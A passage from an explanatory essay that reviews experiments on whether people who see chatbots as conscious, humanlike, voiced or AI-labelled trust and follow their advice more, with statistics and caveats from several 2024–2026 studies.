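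Institutions can combine the two. Marchal and colleagues want the public to help decide how much error is acceptable in fields such as medicine and law, and they want people to have ways to obtain redress. They also suggest public logs in which developers record major changes to a model and retract false outputs. On a smaller scale, the club that runs the hut could test the spring every month, compare the results with the system's replies and put up a notice when they differ. The hiker could then complain to the club if the notice was out of date, and she might reasonably feel let down. She would also have a better reason to believe the reply, because people who can test the water would be checking it.

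## Experiments on whose advice and arguments people accept

A notice at the hut can give the hiker a better reason to rely on the system's reply, but she may never read it. She may go by the system's friendly voice, or by a label saying who wrote the reply. Psychologists can measure how much such things influence people's trust. Their experiments don't show whether that trust is justified, since a machine's answers about springs would be no more accurate if every hiker trusted it more because it seemed to have feelings. But the experiments can test the common worry that people who think a system is conscious will be too ready to do what it tells them.

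### How many people think chatbots are conscious

For *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults in the summer of 2024 whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences, on a scale from 1 ("clearly does not") to 100 ("clearly has"). About 43 percent chose 1. The majority, who allowed at least some possibility, gave an average answer of about 37, well below the middle of the scale.

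In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 75 percent rated it as conscious, choosing one of the top two points on a five-point scale. But when the researchers asked in an open-ended question what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness. Participants more often mentioned how the conversation flowed (32 percent) and how fast the replies came (22 percent).

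The two surveys used different scales and populations, and "conscious" on its own may suggest little more than being alert and responsive. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, adds that the sentence "ChatGPT is conscious" can express at least ten different attitudes. Some people give the answer they think the survey expects, some play along as they would with a cartoon character, and some firmly believe it. The surveys are therefore a poor way to count believers, but they are more useful for comparing people who answered the same question.

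### Advice about the populations of countries

Colombatto and colleagues made that comparison. Each participant answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. After each answer, the screen showed "ChatGPT's choice", and the participant could switch. The advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study, so the researchers could control its accuracy. Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, ten related to intelligence, such as memory and planning, and ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness. About half of the participants gave these ratings before answering the questions.

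The advice conflicted with the participant's own answer on 39 percent of trials, and participants switched on 58.3 percent of those. Switching barely changed their accuracy, which went from 62.7 percent for first answers to 63.1 percent for final answers. The advice was right 62.5 percent of the time.

This does not show that participants were gullible, because switching did not lower their accuracy on average. Each question had two possible answers, so when a participant and the adviser disagreed, exactly one of them was right. They were equally accurate overall, so each was right in about half of those cases. Participants also thought the advice came from ChatGPT, which they could reasonably expect to know more about populations than they did.

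People who thought ChatGPT more conscious were not more willing to take its advice. The correlation was −0.10, which accounts for about 1 percent of the differences in willingness between participants. They did tend to say they trusted ChatGPT's advice more in general, with a correlation of +0.25.

The correlation of −0.10 is barely significant by the usual statistical test (p = 0.043). But the researchers had planned for 200 participants, found the result inconclusive, and then recruited more, which makes that test less informative. They therefore also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. The data were about 50 times more likely if there is no correlation than if there is a positive one, so someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should end up only about 2 percent confident in a positive correlation.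 The data were only about twice as likely if there is no correlation as if there is one in either direction, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the true correlation is zero or slightly negative.

Attributed intelligence predicted behaviour much better. In the main regression, people who rated ChatGPT's intelligence 25 points higher out of 100 switched on roughly 8 percentage points more of the conflicting trials. People who attributed more experience, such as emotion, to ChatGPT took somewhat less of its advice. The Bayes factors for including intelligence and experience in the model were about 635 and 108. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may think of an emotional system as volatile or biased.

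These are correlations between behaviour and beliefs that participants already held, so the beliefs may not have caused the behaviour. People who often used companion apps such as Replika rated ChatGPT as more conscious and also took less of its advice, but whatever draws people to those apps might explain both. Ratings of consciousness also rose with attributed experience and, less strongly, with attributed intelligence. If attributing experience makes people less likely to take advice and attributing intelligence makes them more likely to, the two effects could cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero between consciousness ratings and advice-taking even though both beliefs matter. Researchers need experiments to establish what causes what.

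### Making a system seem more like a person

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) divided 470 US adults into four groups. Three groups watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines that predict words, as tools for everyday tasks, or as companions. The fourth watched no video. The companion video raised the average rating of the models' mental capacities to 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 in the other groups.

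Nine months later the researchers showed the same videos to 604 new participants, who then answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. The companion video again raised the ratings of mental capacities, but it made no detectable difference to how much participants relied on Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta 76.6 percent of the time after the companion video, 75.1 percent after the machine video, 74.4 percent after the tool video and 75.8 percent after no video. The only difference was that participants who had seen the machine video went along with 57 percent of the answers that contradicted themselves, compared with 62 percent for participants as a whole.

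In a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied how humanlike the chatbot was. The most humanlike version had a name and a human emoji, varied its response speed, and behaved warmly. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. Participants then played a trust game in which they could entrust up to 100 points to the AI. They rated the most humanlike version as more human than the least humanlike one by about 0.4 points out of 5 and sent it more messages (a difference of 0.25 standard deviations), but they entrusted almost the same number of points to both (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations).

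That result is strong evidence about human-likeness but weaker evidence about consciousness, because the humanlike design did not significantly change how conscious people thought the chatbot was. It didn't significantly change how competent they thought it was either, which may be why they didn't trust it more. The effect on trust may also vary by country. Brazilians reported more trust in the humanlike chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version with only the humanlike appearance and manner of reply. Each group had about 100 people per country, so these differences need replication.

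In a smaller experiment, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026, *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*) changed a chatbot's instructions to vary its competence, warmth and empathy separately. The 115 participants, most of them young adults, had 18 exchanges each with the chatbot. Stated trust was 2.3 points higher on a seven-point scale for the most competent version than for the least competent, and 0.6 points higher for the warmest than for the coldest. Warmth made the chatbot seem much more human, while competence did not. People also saw the chatbot as more human when it seemed to share their feelings, but this had no detectable effect on trust. Seeming to understand their feelings raised trust by about half a point.

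Speech may be an exception. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 Americans use a simulated language model that either only displayed its replies or also spoke them. People who heard the voice found the system more humanlike and rated the same information as more accurate. Whether the system called itself "I" or "the system" affected accuracy ratings in only one context. People who rate information as more accurate may not be more likely to act on it.

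### The same words under different names

Researchers can also keep the text the same and change only its stated author. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some read nothing about its author. On average, the message moved people's support by 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label reduced this by 1.0 point compared with the human label, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a reduction of 2.9 points to an increase of 0.8. The difference was not statistically significant, but the interval includes a reduction of more than a quarter of the message's average effect. Both labels mentioned expertise,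 which may have mattered more to readers than whether the expert was human.

Experiments with conversations gave a similar result at first. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people talk with GPT-4o, which argued against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and in the other beliefs by about 5. These effects did not differ significantly by whether participants were told they were talking to an AI or to an "expert", or by whether the model wrote in a humanlike style. Only 45 percent of the expert group clearly described their partner as human, but excluding people who had detected the AI did not change the result.

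Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected people to be persuaded more if they were told they were talking to an AI, because they might feel less judged by a machine. They recruited people in the US and the UK who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory, and analysed data from 554 of them. The control group, about a third of these, talked with Claude Sonnet 4 about the fire department, and their beliefs hardly changed. With the others, the model argued against the conspiracy theory they believed. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

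Part of that gap may arise because the researchers left out 87 people in the human-label group who had doubted that their partner was human, and who may have been more sceptical than the rest. About 180 people remained in that group. If the 87 had changed their minds as much as people in the AI group did, the average for everyone given the human label would be about 11 points. If they had not changed their minds at all, it would be just under 9. The human label would still come out ahead, but by much less.

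Ballot and colleagues also found that participants thought the supposed human was more neutral, which statistically accounted for much of the difference between the labels' effects. Among those who knew they were talking to an AI, belief change had almost no correlation (0.02) with how far they thought the AI acted intentionally or could have chosen to reply otherwise. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* also suggests that neutrality matters. People who had heard that a model was politically biased found it less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations after the stronger warning. Worrying about bias is sensible because a biased source may leave out evidence.

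The clearest effect of a label on judgments of reasoning comes from *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), in which 505 Americans rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be good because it is traditional. Each participant saw only one label, and the same comments appeared under every label. The table gives average ratings out of 5.

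| Label on the comments | Logic of the fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Participants rated sound comments similarly under every label. They rated fallacious comments about the same with the AI label as with no label, but were more lenient with the human label. Participants who saw "human" or "human with AI assistance" also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they checked less carefully. The comments contained everything a reader needed to find the fallacy, so the supposed author should not have mattered.

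It can be more reasonable for a label to affect readers' beliefs when they have nothing to check. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labelling an image as AI-generated reduced belief in the claim the image implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph of a flood is evidence of a flood because a camera recorded the scene, and a viewer who sees the label learns that no camera did. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that readers also doubted labelled headlines that were true or written by people, because they assumed that AI had produced them with no human involvement. The hiker's "yes" is more like a headline than a policy argument, so a label could affect her more, though whether it should depends on how accurate such replies are.

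Across a much larger set of experiments, the average difference between AI and human sources is small. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human sources were about equally good at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, though AI was less effective at changing people's intentions. The quality of the text can matter more than the label. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 participants rated advice 0.26 standard deviations higher when it was labelled as written by a person, but they rated advice that an AI had actually written 0.53 standard deviations higher than human advice, regardless of the label.

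### Saying and doing

People's stated trust in a system can differ from how much they use its advice. Colombatto and colleagues found that attributed consciousness was associated with more stated trust but not with more advice-taking. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, people who had seen the companion video said they trusted language models less than people who had seen the tool video did (4.31 against 4.77 out of 7), but in the second experiment the companion and tool groups relied on Theta about equally.

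People who said they trusted ChatGPT more did tend to take more of its advice in the population task. The correlation was 0.58 for trust in its advice on that task and 0.41 for trust in general. Some of the mismatch probably arises because the general question is broad and the task is narrow. Someone who likes talking to a chatbot about her day may say she trusts it "in general" and still doubt what it says about Colombia. When Colombatto and colleagues asked about trust on the population task alone, the correlation between trust and attributed consciousness was 0.11, down from 0.25 for general trust, and the Bayes factor no longer favoured a link.

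A survey in which users praise a caring chatbot is weak evidence that they will rely on it for facts. Making a system seem to have feelings can lead people to write to it more and, in some groups, to regard it as a friend, but on present evidence it does not generally make them act on the system's factual claims. It can also backfire. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) reviews evidence that emotive language and the word "I" increase a system's credibility, but that users who expect more of it are angrier when it fails.

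Most of the evidence comes from brief, low-stakes encounters. Colombatto and colleagues point out that apparent emotion might matter more when people ask about relationships or their mental health. People who have confided in a companion app for a year may also behave differently from people who have just met a chatbot. Developers who make such an app seem to care should test how its own users respond to both its good and bad advice.

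Apparent competence is the larger risk in factual matters, because people act on it and often misjudge it. Chen and colleagues' participants agreed with Theta at least as often when it was wrong (80 percent) as when it was right (71 percent). They noticed contradictions, agreeing with 62 percent of the answers that contained one and 85 percent of the others. This caution could not make them more accurate in the experiment, because the researchers had made both kinds of answer wrong equally often, but it would help with a real system whose contradictions tend to accompany mistakes. A hiking app could also show that the system had been right about only three of five springs below old mines, which would give the hiker a reason to carry water however kind the app sounded.
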